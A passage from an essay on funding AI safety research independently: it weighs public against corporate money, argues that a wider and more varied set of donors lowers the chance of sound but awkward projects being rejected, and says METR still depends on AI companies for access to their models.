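Public funding makes researchers less dependent on companies but can make them dependent on the government. That dependence is acceptable for research on misaligned models, where the government wants accurate findings. It is a problem for research on how a president might use AI to seize power, because the president's officials might control the budget. Legislatures could fund that work instead, with budgets fixed for several years, and governments could fund research into each other. Publicly funded programs can also take company money, as the UK's Alignment Project has.

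A wider set of donors seems the most practical improvement for now, but only if the donors think differently from one another. If each funder has a 70% chance of rejecting a sound but awkward project and three funders decide independently, the chance that all three reject it is 34%. With five funders, it is 17%. If they all rely on the same advisers, it stays at 70% however many there are. The foundations behind Humanity AI are therefore valuable, because they come from outside effective altruism and care more about corporate power than about extinction. New donors from Anthropic would add less if they gave through the same few funds.

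None of these remedies gives reviewers a right of access. METR has sought donors outside the usual network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, but it still depends on the companies for access. A law guaranteeing that access would protect METR from the pressure this dependence creates, which donors cannot remove.
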